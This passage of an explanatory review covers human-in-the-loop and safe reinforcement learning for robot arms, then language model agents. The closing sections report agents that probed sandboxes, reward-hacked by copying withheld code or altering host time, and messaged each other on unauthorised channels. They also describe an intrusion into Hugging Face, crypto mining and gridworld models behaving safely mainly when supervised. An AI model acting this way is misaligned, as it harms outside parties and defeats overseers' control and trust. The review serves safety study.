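The best-known method of this kind is HIL-SERL, from the University of California, Berkeley. Luo, Xu and colleagues described it in 2024 in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, and *Science Robotics* published the study in 2025.

Training begins with a success detector. An operator steers the arm through the task for about five minutes and collects some 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of anything else. A small network learns to tell them apart, and its output becomes the reward, 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. The detector usually labels more than 95% of test images correctly, but even that can be too few, because it checks the scene at every step, roughly a hundred times in a ten-second episode. If it mistook just 1% of unsuccessful images for success, and the mistakes were independent, 63% of failed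 episodes would contain at least one false success. Real mistakes tend to cluster because neighbouring images look alike, which lowers that share, but Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, warn that a detector with 95% precision can still produce many errors once training starts. They had their operator correct wrong labels with a foot pedal, and retrained the detector on the corrections.

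Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. These go into a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that the learner can reuse. A second buffer holds every step from training. Each update draws half its data from each buffer, so the few successful human examples keep appearing even when the policy almost never succeeds.

The policy then starts to control the arm, while a low-level controller limits the force. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse, and usually does so because the arm is stuck or heading for a state it can't recover from. The system stores the operator's steps in both buffers and the policy's own steps only in the training buffer. It uses the operator's actions as further experience for estimating Q, the expected return of each action, rather than as right answers, so the policy can end up faster and more reliable than the person who corrected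 it.

Takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise short, specific corrections because long takeovers that end in success make the learner overestimate the value of the situations that led to them, which is a form of misassigned credit.

The researchers trained twelve skills, including computer assembly and knocking one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. For comparison, they trained imitation policies on the same number of human episodes. The table gives a selection.

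| Task | Training time (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds to complete, imitation | Seconds to complete, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Assemble a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
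| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |

All twelve skills reached a 100% success rate, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation learning, and the average time to complete a task fell from 9.6 seconds to 5.4. Only the timing belt skill took more than 2.5 hours to train. The Jenga policy learned from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts, without human corrections, because a person can't usefully correct a whip's motion once it has started.

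Training all twelve took just under 24 hours, compared with months for QT-Opt. But QT-Opt's policy could pick up unfamiliar objects, while each HIL-SERL policy does one job in a small workspace. Zhao and colleagues tested HIL-SERL under looser conditions, in which objects could move by up to 30 cm along each axis and the gripper could rotate freely. It closed the lid of a bin in 93% of trials, pushed a T-shaped block into place in 27%, and hung a decorative knot on a hook in none. They were also testing their own rival method and ran only 15 trials per task, but a larger workspace does give the policy far more wrong actions to try.

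### What the operator does all day

Training hours alone don't show how much of the work a person does. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL on five tasks, and a human controlled the arm for 34.3% of all steps and 49.8% of the steps in towel folding. These figures leave out the time the operator must spend watching the arm in case it needs help.

Much of this labour has little to do with danger. The pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues covered 24 training runs on three tasks, and about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps were interventions. People stepped in after the arm had stopped getting closer to success for a while. Earlier models of human behaviour assume that people take over in response to a bad action, but the quality of the latest action hardly differed between moments when people took over and moments when they didn't.

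The corrections could also conflict with what the policy was learning. An operator might keep grasping an object from the left while the policy was settling on a grasp from the right that worked just as well. A system that copied every correction would then have to learn two incompatible grasps.

Zhao and colleagues designed their method, SiLRI, around this problem. It estimates how consistent the operator is in each situation. The policy has to stay close to the human action where the operator does much the same thing each time, as when picking up the knot. Where human actions vary a lot, as they do near the hook, the policy is freer to follow its own estimates of Q. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate about 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, in at most half the time. After 60 minutes of training, it hung the knot every time. A method that only imitated the corrections fell to a 40% success rate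 on the knot as flawed examples accumulated.

The researchers compared a practised operator with a novice on the block-pushing task to see how much skill matters. The practised operator needed 99 steps to finish an episode and the novice 125. SiLRI reached about 74% and varied little between the two operators, while imitation averaged 63% and was much less stable. This is weak evidence about operators in general because the comparison included only one person at each skill level.

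Helping the robot too often also slows learning. The SiLRI team told its operators to complete the first three to five episodes by hand, then let the arm fail, even when it set off in the wrong direction. If it went badly wrong twice in the same place, they were to step in earlier there the next time. After five failures in a row, they were to demonstrate the whole task again. A good operator therefore has to sit through many failures and judge which are worth correcting.

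Another way to save labour is to get more out of each correction. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, which adds a bonus to the reward for steps in which a person took over. This encourages the policy to try similar actions without forcing it to copy them. The bonus becomes rarer in the training data as people take over less often. They report success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead filters the data, skipping samples that would suddenly make the policy's choices much less varied and those that would barely affect them. Across ten tasks, success rose by 24.9% and interventions fell by 9.3%, a modest saving in labour.

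### Handing the takeovers to a machine

Automating the takeovers saves more human effort. UniIntervene does this by detecting the stalls that prompt people to take over. A network trained beforehand on successful and failed episodes estimates how far the task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a healthy episode, this estimate should rise by at least a small amount at every step. The system adds up the recent shortfalls, giving older steps less weight, and multiplies the total by the progress still to be made. In an invented example with equal weights, if the expected gain is 0.02 per step and the arm makes no progress for ten steps, the shortfalls total 0.2. The risk score is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 at a progress of 0.3, but only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 at 0.9, so a pause just before the end rarely triggers a takeover. When the score is high enough, the system looks up a similar situation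 from past interventions and steers the arm towards a better state that it reached afterwards.

With UniIntervene added to HIL-SERL, average success on the five tasks rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The paper's abstract reports these as relative changes, 8.6% more success and 57% fewer interventions. The seven extra successes in 100 test episodes could be due to chance. The fall in human control is more convincing because it was large on every task. But the system can only retrieve recoveries that resemble earlier ones, so it depends on human corrections from previous training.

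Liu and colleagues use much less human data. Their system, AutoSERL, needs only one demonstration, which it uses to guide the robot. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point on the current stretch of the demonstrated path, a motion planner returns it to that point, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. Once the policy completes an episode with fewer than ten of these interventions, the system stops intervening permanently.

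AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test episodes on each of six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a human operator, took 6 to 70 minutes to do the same and was faster only on the USB plug. AutoSERL also learned to insert a plug in 54 steps from a clumsy demonstration that took 99. However, every episode in these tests began from the same arrangement, and people labelled the rewards and chose the recovery points on the path.

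The method did less well in another laboratory. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems on five tasks with matched training budgets.

| System | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

One failure helps explain AutoSERL's result. In a ring-moving task, the gripper sometimes closed without grasping the ring. AutoSERL then guided the empty gripper along the demonstrated path, because its corrections cover the arm's position but not whether the gripper is holding anything.

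UniIntervene++ is the October 2026 successor to UniIntervene, from the same group. At each decision point, a scheduler gives control to the learning policy, to a controller that steers back towards a demonstration, or to a hand-structured program that locates the objects and carries out the task in set moves. The scheduler learns from the results which to choose, and receives a small penalty for using either helper. It must sometimes let the policy run without help for a stretch, so that good assistance doesn't hide how much the policy has learned. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

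The 0.77% intervention rate doesn't count the work of preparing the task program. A person or an automatic helper controlled the robot for 56% of all steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL, but nearly all of this help was now automatic. In a test on two of the tasks, removing the task program cut the success rate to zero. Much of the operator's work has therefore moved to whoever prepares that program. A person also remained available to override the robot for safety, mostly early in training, when the policy was most likely to act dangerously.

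### Starting from a pretrained robot policy

People still learn these tasks much faster than robots do. Zhao and colleagues note that an unskilled operator can hang the knot after a few minutes of practice at the controls, while the learning systems need at least an hour. They suggest starting training from a policy that already has some manual skills.

Such policies now exist and are called *vision-language-action models*. Developers take a network pretrained on images and text and train it further on recordings of many robot tasks, so that it can turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. In their UniIntervene tests, Deng, Gao and colleagues included π0.5, a model of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. After fine-tuning on 20 demonstrations per task, without reinforcement learning, it picked out an eggplant from among other objects in 95% of episodes,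 slightly more often than HIL-SERL. It folded a towel in 70% of episodes but inserted a memory card in only 10%, compared with 85% for HIL-SERL. Pretraining gave the model much of what grasping requires but little of the fine control that insertion needs. Even so, starting with a 10% success rate is far better for learning from reward than starting with zero.

Physical Intelligence combined a pretrained policy with learning from reward in *π∗0.6* (2025). Its method, RECAP, uses three forms of human feedback: demonstrations, labels marking the robot's own attempts as successes or failures, and corrections from operators who take over during those attempts. A value function learns to predict how close the robot is to finishing. RECAP compares these predictions with what happened to compute each action's advantage, which it then reduces to a label of good or bad.

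The policy then learns by imitation from all the data, including the bad actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the label for good actions. The robot can therefore learn from its failures without a policy gradient, which is hard to apply to this type of model because there is no simple way to compute the probability of a movement.

The company tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso with a professional machine. It reports that on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These household and workplace tasks take much longer than the insertions in most HIL-SERL experiments, which last a few seconds. However, the company measured the results itself, and operators were on hand to correct the robots as they learned.

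RECAP labels every human correction as good, which assumes that the operator is right. Findings by Teegavarapu and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption. Their bonus for takeovers guides the policy less strongly, and the policy can learn to disregard it. In 2026 they applied the bonus to pretrained vision-language-action models, and they report improvements on two tasks that need both arms.

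## Keeping robots safe while they explore

Most of the takeovers in the previous section happened because the arm had stalled. A person at the controls can also stop a robot from breaking something or hurting someone. Reinforcement learning makes this necessary because a robot that learns by trial which actions are harmful has to take some of them. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, give the example of a self-driving car that would have to bump into a post to learn not to bump into posts.

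Harm during training is a separate problem from an unsafe final policy. A car might crash ten thousand times in training before it drives perfectly. A robot that trains behind a fence hurts nobody while it learns, but it may later swing its arm through space where people are standing. Simulators and fences, where available, work well for preventing harm during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post releasing a set of test environments, notes that a factory can shut down an arm when a person comes near, but that such simple measures won't always be possible for systems that work in a wider range of conditions.

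### A limit on expected cost

Researchers usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the learner receives a reward for progress on the task and, separately, a cost for harm. Training then aims to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is a limit that the designer chooses. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 on every step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

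The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right size for the penalty is hard to know. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot accumulated very high costs when the penalty was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. Most designers would find it easier to name an acceptable rate of collisions than to guess the right penalty.

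The *Lagrangian* method finds the penalty during training. It trains the policy to maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ is a penalty that can't go below zero, and after each batch of episodes it updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

λ rises when the policy's cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, and the step size η controls how fast λ changes. OpenAI compares λ to a fine for collisions that increases until reckless driving is no longer worthwhile.

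The robot can do a lot of damage before the fine is high enough to make it careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery robot can earn a reward of 1.3 per trip by rushing, with 0.5 collisions on average, or 1.0 by going carefully, with 0.1 collisions. Rushing earns more overall until the fine per collision reaches 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Suppose also that the limit is 0.1 collisions per trip, the fine starts at zero, and the step size η is 0.1. Each batch of rushed trips then raises the fine by 0.04, so it takes 19 batches to pass 0.75. At 100 trips per batch, the robot has had about 950 collisions by then, compared with the 190 that the limit would have allowed. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which is only that the policy will meet the limit once training has converged.

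Even then, the policy meets the limit only on average. A limit of 0.1 collisions per trip allows 99 clean trips followed by one with ten collisions. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper behind Safety Gym, lists stricter versions, such as a limit on the probability of a very costly episode or on the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. These rule out more bad policies, but the learner still has to estimate the costs from experience, even if d is set to zero. Every version also needs a detector that registers each kind of harm, and the designer has to build it before training starts.

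### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or only slightly over it. CPO uses the latest batch of episodes to predict how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps predicted cost within d. If estimation errors have already pushed the policy too far over the limit, the next update only reduces cost.

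The paper proves a worst-case bound for the idealised update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far one update can move the policy, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the most that choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one can change expected cost in any situation. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the bound allows expected cost to exceed its limit by about 1,400 times ε. If ε is 0.01, that is an excess of 14, on a scale where a robot that did something unsafe at every step would score 100. The bound is much too loose to certify a real training run. It also assumes that a small update to the old policy can meet the limit, which may not be true for an untrained robot.

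CPO did much better in the simulations than its bound guarantees. Its cost settled close to the limit in all the tasks Achiam and colleagues tried, while a Lagrangian method sometimes overshot it. One overshoot came around the 350th update, when the four-legged robot learned to run, because its behaviour changed faster than the penalty could adjust.

Safety Gym produced the opposite result in 2019. In each of its 18 simulated environments, one of three robots must move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. The table gives averages over all 18, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1. TRPO is an earlier relative of PPO.

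| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO's final policies went well over the limit, while the Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it but lost at least two thirds of the reward. The last column, cost per step over all of training, matters most for exploration. Ray and colleagues proposed this measure because it includes everything unsafe that happened during training. Policies that ended near the limit had still incurred about a quarter of unconstrained PPO's cost per step, although the limit allowed some of that.

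According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many later benchmark studies compare algorithms only by the reward and cost of the final policy. A method could rank first on both measures and still have crashed the most during training. *GUARD* (2023) built on Safety Gym to provide a common platform that researchers can extend with new algorithms. Rankings on such platforms help in choosing between algorithms, but they come from simulated robots and are weak evidence of how often a particular real robot will do harm.

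### Filters between the policy and the motors

A constraint changes what the policy tends to do, whereas a filter can block a single action before the robot carries it out, even if the policy has learned nothing yet.

One such filter is a *shield*, which engineers compute from a formal model of the robot and its surroundings. Suppose a cart moves towards a wall at up to 3 cells per step and can change its speed by only 1 per step. From full speed it needs 3 free cells to stop, because it moves 2 cells, then 1, then none. With only 2 free cells ahead, a cart at full speed is certain to crash. Engineers work backwards from the crashes to find every state like this, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to such a state. If the cart is moving at speed 2 with 5 free cells ahead, the shield blocks acceleration but lets the cart keep its speed.

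A shield can prevent every crash, including the first, if the model covers everything that can happen. Engineers can often write such a model for a warehouse cart, but they can't easily write one for an arm pressing a flexible cable into a clip, for the same reasons that simulators handle such tasks badly.

*Control barrier functions* apply a similar idea to continuous motion. The engineer defines a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and the filter permits only commands that satisfy

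dh/dt ≥ −k·h

For a gripper above a table, h can be its height above the lowest permitted point. The rule limits its downward speed to k times that height. With k at 2 per second, the gripper may descend at up to 20 cm per second at a height of 10 cm, but only 2 cm per second at 1 cm, so it slows as it approaches the boundary and never crosses it. If the policy outputs a faster descent, the filter substitutes the closest permitted command. Ray and colleagues warn that the substitution can depend on how the designer represents actions, since the closest command in joint angles may not be the closest in gripper position.

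A barrier function needs a sensor that measures h and an accurate model of how commands change h. If the gripper picks up a tool longer than the one in the model, the tool can strike the table while h is still positive.

### A person with a veto

People can recognise many dangers that nobody has written into a model. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human vetoes on three Atari games, where they could count failures without any real damage. They defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

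At each step, the learner proposed an action. If the action looked catastrophic, a human overseer replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. Saunders and Sastry were the overseers for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game running slowly enough for them to react. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

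Without oversight, the learners caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also worked on learners it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but the learner never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the learner forgot the penalty. Once a learner avoids an action, it stops receiving examples of the penalty, and later updates can make the action likely again. Even after one learner had mastered the game, its probability of taking the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A learner that has behaved safely for a long time can therefore become dangerous again if it keeps learning, so the Blocker has to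 stay in place.

Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment sends the player back through part of the first level, which can earn more points than playing on, and learners are known to exploit this. An early Blocker prevented the usual form of this exploit, but after 16 million frames the learner discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger in that unusual position, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

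All three games suited the method because a single action at the last moment could prevent each catastrophe. An overseer needs much more skill to spot a mistake hundreds of steps before its consequences. Speed is also a difficulty, because the person took 0.8 seconds on average to judge each Pong observation, long enough for a robot arm running at ten commands per second to issue eight commands.

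Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per judgement, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The ratio was so low because an untrained learner tries catastrophic actions constantly. Once the learner had mostly stopped trying them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or about 330 eight-hour shifts. A more cautious learner thus makes the Blocker more expensive to train. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate is at least a year.

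The researchers suggest calling on the person only when the learner approaches something unfamiliar. Deng and colleagues cite ThriftyDAgger, an imitation method for robots that bases interventions on novelty and risk. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) let a language model, instead of a person, override policies that had already finished training on a small grid with holes to avoid. The language model intervened only when a policy was uncertain. This did not consistently improve results on familiar map sizes, though it reached a reward of 0.95 out of 1 in transfer tests. Any such trigger misses cases in which the system is confident and wrong.

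### Three thousand clean trials

It takes many trials to show that a robot rarely fails. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur in fewer than 1 trial in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At a minute per trial, that takes 50 hours, far longer than HIL-SERL needed to learn any of its skills.

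AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials of each task. At the same confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 6%. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, or nearly six years of continuous running.

The count of clean trials also restarts whenever the policy changes, which happens constantly during training, because an earlier policy's trials can't give the same assurance about the current one, as the forgetting in Pong shows. A fixed filter helps because some of the evidence about it still applies after the policy changes. But the trials have to resemble the situations in which the filter will be used. The Road Runner learner eventually reached a position that the Blocker handled badly, after millions of frames with little sign of the problem.

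### What a person's preference adds

The methods so far require someone to describe harm in advance or recognise it in time to block it. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning point out that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn costs from human judgements, and that some costs, such as one for hitting a person, should carry over between tasks. Two methods from 2026 learn from human judgements about safety without a separate cost function.

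*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a real arm to press a bell. The reward was 1 for success, whatever path the arm took, but an arm that comes in from the side can tip the bell over. A policy trained without preferences hurried towards the bell and often moved sideways near it. To add a penalty for sideways movement, the designers would have had to think of it first and decide where it should apply, whereas an operator only has to see the arm going wrong and take over.

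OHP-RL stores each takeover as a comparison between the operator's action and the one the policy had proposed. Training pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from its own proposal. A learned weight between 0 and 1 sets the strength of this pull in each situation. The weight is larger where the operator's action has a higher estimated return than the policy's current choice, and training pushes it towards zero where nobody intervened. On the bell task, the weight ended up highest in the area where a sideways approach was most dangerous.

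With no human help after training, OHP-RL pushed a ball to its target in 70% of trials, compared with 46% for SiLRI and 36% for HIL-SERL. It moved a sandbag successfully in 68% of trials, about the same as SiLRI's 66% and far above HIL-SERL's 16%. The researchers then repeated the sandbag task with human takeovers that only moved the arm away from danger, without advancing the task. SiLRI fell to 30% and OHP-RL to 52%. A person can often tell that an action is dangerous without knowing the best alternative, and OHP-RL makes better use of that knowledge than SiLRI.

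The method needs a success classifier and some expert demonstrations before training, and an attentive operator throughout. While the policy is learning, the operator prevents harm, not the algorithm. Mo and colleagues measured success, takeovers and episode length but didn't count dangerous contacts, so the evidence for safer movement comes mainly from the bell task.

Kazantzidis and colleagues move the dangerous trials into a learned simulator. Their system, DROPJ, first trains a model on recordings of past episodes to predict what happens next. A person then plays in this simulator for a few minutes and can crash freely. They then compare pairs of short clips and say which is better and whether safety was the reason. These answers train a reward model. To act in the real environment, the system tries many action sequences in the simulator, carries out the first steps of the best one and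 plans again.

The reason for a preference affects how strongly the reward model separates the two clips. An ordinary preference might get a target probability of 0.75, while a preference given because the other clip was unsafe gets 1. The model converts the difference between the clips' total predicted rewards into a probability, and a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, meets the 0.75 target. A target of 1 can never be fully met, so the difference keeps growing for as long as training continues. Without reasons, rejecting a clip for a slow lap and rejecting one for a crash would get the same target.

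In tests with real users on a car-racing game, these reasons improved the aspects of safety that users had named, though performance or other aspects of safety sometimes got worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour can still occur in real use if the reward model doesn't capture a safety requirement. DROPJ also needs recordings that are varied enough to train a useful simulator. If no recording shows a car driving over a pothole, the simulator has little basis for predicting what would happen, and someone may have to drive over one to collect that data.

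## When language model agents explore real computers

A language model practising maths explores at least as freely as a robot arm, and it may write millions of wrong answers during a training run. The trials themselves harm nobody, because each action only adds a token to the text, and the grading program gives a wrong answer a 0 and discards it.

A *language model agent* also writes tokens, but some of them form commands that software carries out. With a command line, an agent can delete files, install programs, use up computing power or send data to other machines. Each command can change the computer that the next one runs on. If that computer has a network connection, the effects can reach people who have nothing to do with the training.

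Most safeguards for robots start from a description of harm, such as a force limit or a minimum height above the table. Similar descriptions are hard to write for a computer because the same command can be right in one situation and disastrous in another. Deleting a folder is correct if the task is to clear out old files, but not if the folder holds the only copy of someone's work. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, add that nobody can list all the safe actions either without reducing the system to handwritten rules. Constrained training has the same problem because its constraints also depend on such descriptions.

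An untrained robot arm explores clumsily, whereas a language model starts with what its base model learned about how software works, so when it tries something unusual, the attempt may well succeed. There are also far too many attempts for an operator to watch each one, ready to stop it. If one episode in 100,000 contains a harmful command, a run of a million episodes will contain about ten such episodes.

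### Probing that earned a reward

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to contain the effects of commands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes the company's later review of the training episodes. During one run, agents tried more and more often to probe beyond the limits of their tasks, mainly by searching for hidden files or grading code, inspecting system settings and testing what their tools would let them do. Some of these attempts earned rewards, so training reinforced them.

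The company's technical report gives two examples. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a specified time on a practice copy of a social media site. The interface had no function for setting the time, so the agent changed the time through the computer that hosted the site, and it also received a positive reward.

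Nobody could have completed the second task in the intended way. OpenAI blames such cases on unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors, which are hard to eliminate when a run uses so many tasks. Impossible tasks do more damage than wasting episodes, because when no permitted action leads to success, only episodes that break the rules can earn a reward. Suppose 16 agents attempt such a task under GRPO, and 15 stay within the limits and fail while one gets round them and succeeds. As the only success in its group, the rule-breaking attempt gets a large advantage, so the update makes the violation more likely and the honest attempts slightly less likely.

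Broken tasks also led the agents to communicate. On 12 May, an agent whose training task depended on a missing file left a note on a shared service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from other training tasks in which agents were allowed to work together.

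These findings come from OpenAI's own review, which relied on automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, improved with hindsight. They are good evidence that probing increased and that some of it earned reward. To show that the reward caused the increase, OpenAI would need a comparison run in which probing earned no reward. The company says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

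A training run at Alibaba had a similar problem in 2025. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that an agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning without being told to. The researchers were training it for programming tasks in an environment that their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes as secure and sandboxed. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the attempt set off internal security alarms. Mining does not help complete a programming task, so learning from reward explains it less easily than it explains OpenAI's examples.

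### Unsolved tasks in an evaluation

The most serious harm at OpenAI happened later, during an evaluation in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An evaluation measures a model without updating it, but the agents still have to search for actions that work, and that search can do damage.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Its creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised channel, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the channel. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate because an agent that can't solve its task works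 for longer.

Many of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating. They continued for days because public material about the test suggested that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra intrusions gained them nothing. Knowing the reward isn't enough for a developer to predict what an agent will try, because the agent may be mistaken about what the reward is.

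The model behind most of the intrusion was trained in May and June, when agents were already using the shared service to communicate and had found unintended access to the internet. It seems plausible that the model brought those habits to the evaluation, but the evaluation also lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its products' instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate at which the model compromised infrastructure during these tasks by more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect for measures that leave the policy itself unchanged, but a hundredfold reduction would still leave many cases in a training run with millions of episodes.

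### Settling for the nearest reward

An agent that explores too little can also be unsafe. If it settles on the first behaviour that earns a reward, it never produces the episodes it would need to learn a better one. Çağatan and Zhao studied this with the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small maps published in 2017. Some maps have both a visible reward, which the agent tries to raise, and a hidden score that measures whether it did what the designers wanted.

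In one study, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on text versions of four maps. The prompt showed the map and the available moves but didn't state the goal. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden tile, and crossing it reduces the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps of a circuit, and they reward it for passing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile instead of completing laps.

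| Map and model size | Visible reward after training | Hidden score after training | Approximate maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 | 40 for both scores |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 | 40 for both scores |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 | 50 visible, 45 hidden |

Before training, the models scored near the minimum on both measures, so the gap between the scores came from reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two maps stopped before they fully converged.

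Çağatan and Zhao attribute both failures to poor exploration. A pretrained model can read the map and head straight for the nearest reward. Nearly all the episodes in a group then use the same shortcut, so GRPO has no better episodes to compare them with. They say the models settled on the shortcut without discovering the safe policy.

This explanation fits Boat Race well. Full laps would have earned more than twice the visible reward the models settled for, so a few successful laps might have changed what they learned. It fits Absent Supervisor less well. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that, on a version of the same map, crossing the tile unsupervised earns 47 points of visible reward and the safe detour earns 41. Because the unsafe route earns more, a learner that had tried both would still cross whenever the supervisor was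 away, and more exploration wouldn't change that.

The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, may have found the detour. With Gallego's scoring and a supervisor present half the time, a policy that always crossed would average 32 points of visible reward. The model averaged about 40, which it could reach only by taking the detour in some of the supervised episodes. If the two versions of the map use the same scoring, the model had learned to be careful mainly when the supervisor was present, which could mislead anyone who tested it only under supervision.

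Exploration was clearly the problem on a third map, Island Navigation, where the visible reward and the safety score are the same. The agent loses a point for every step, and stepping into the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. The 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal reliably in one run, but results varied between runs. The models did learn the fourth map, whose layout changes after training.

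### Asking for exploration and paying for it

Çağatan and Zhao then tried to make the models explore more. In one prompt, they told the model to consider areas it had not visited and to check whether the obvious move was best. Behaviour became more varied at first, which delayed the failure, but once the model found the high-scoring shortcut in Absent Supervisor, it converged on the same unsafe policy. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help, and neither did a method that assigns credit to individual steps.

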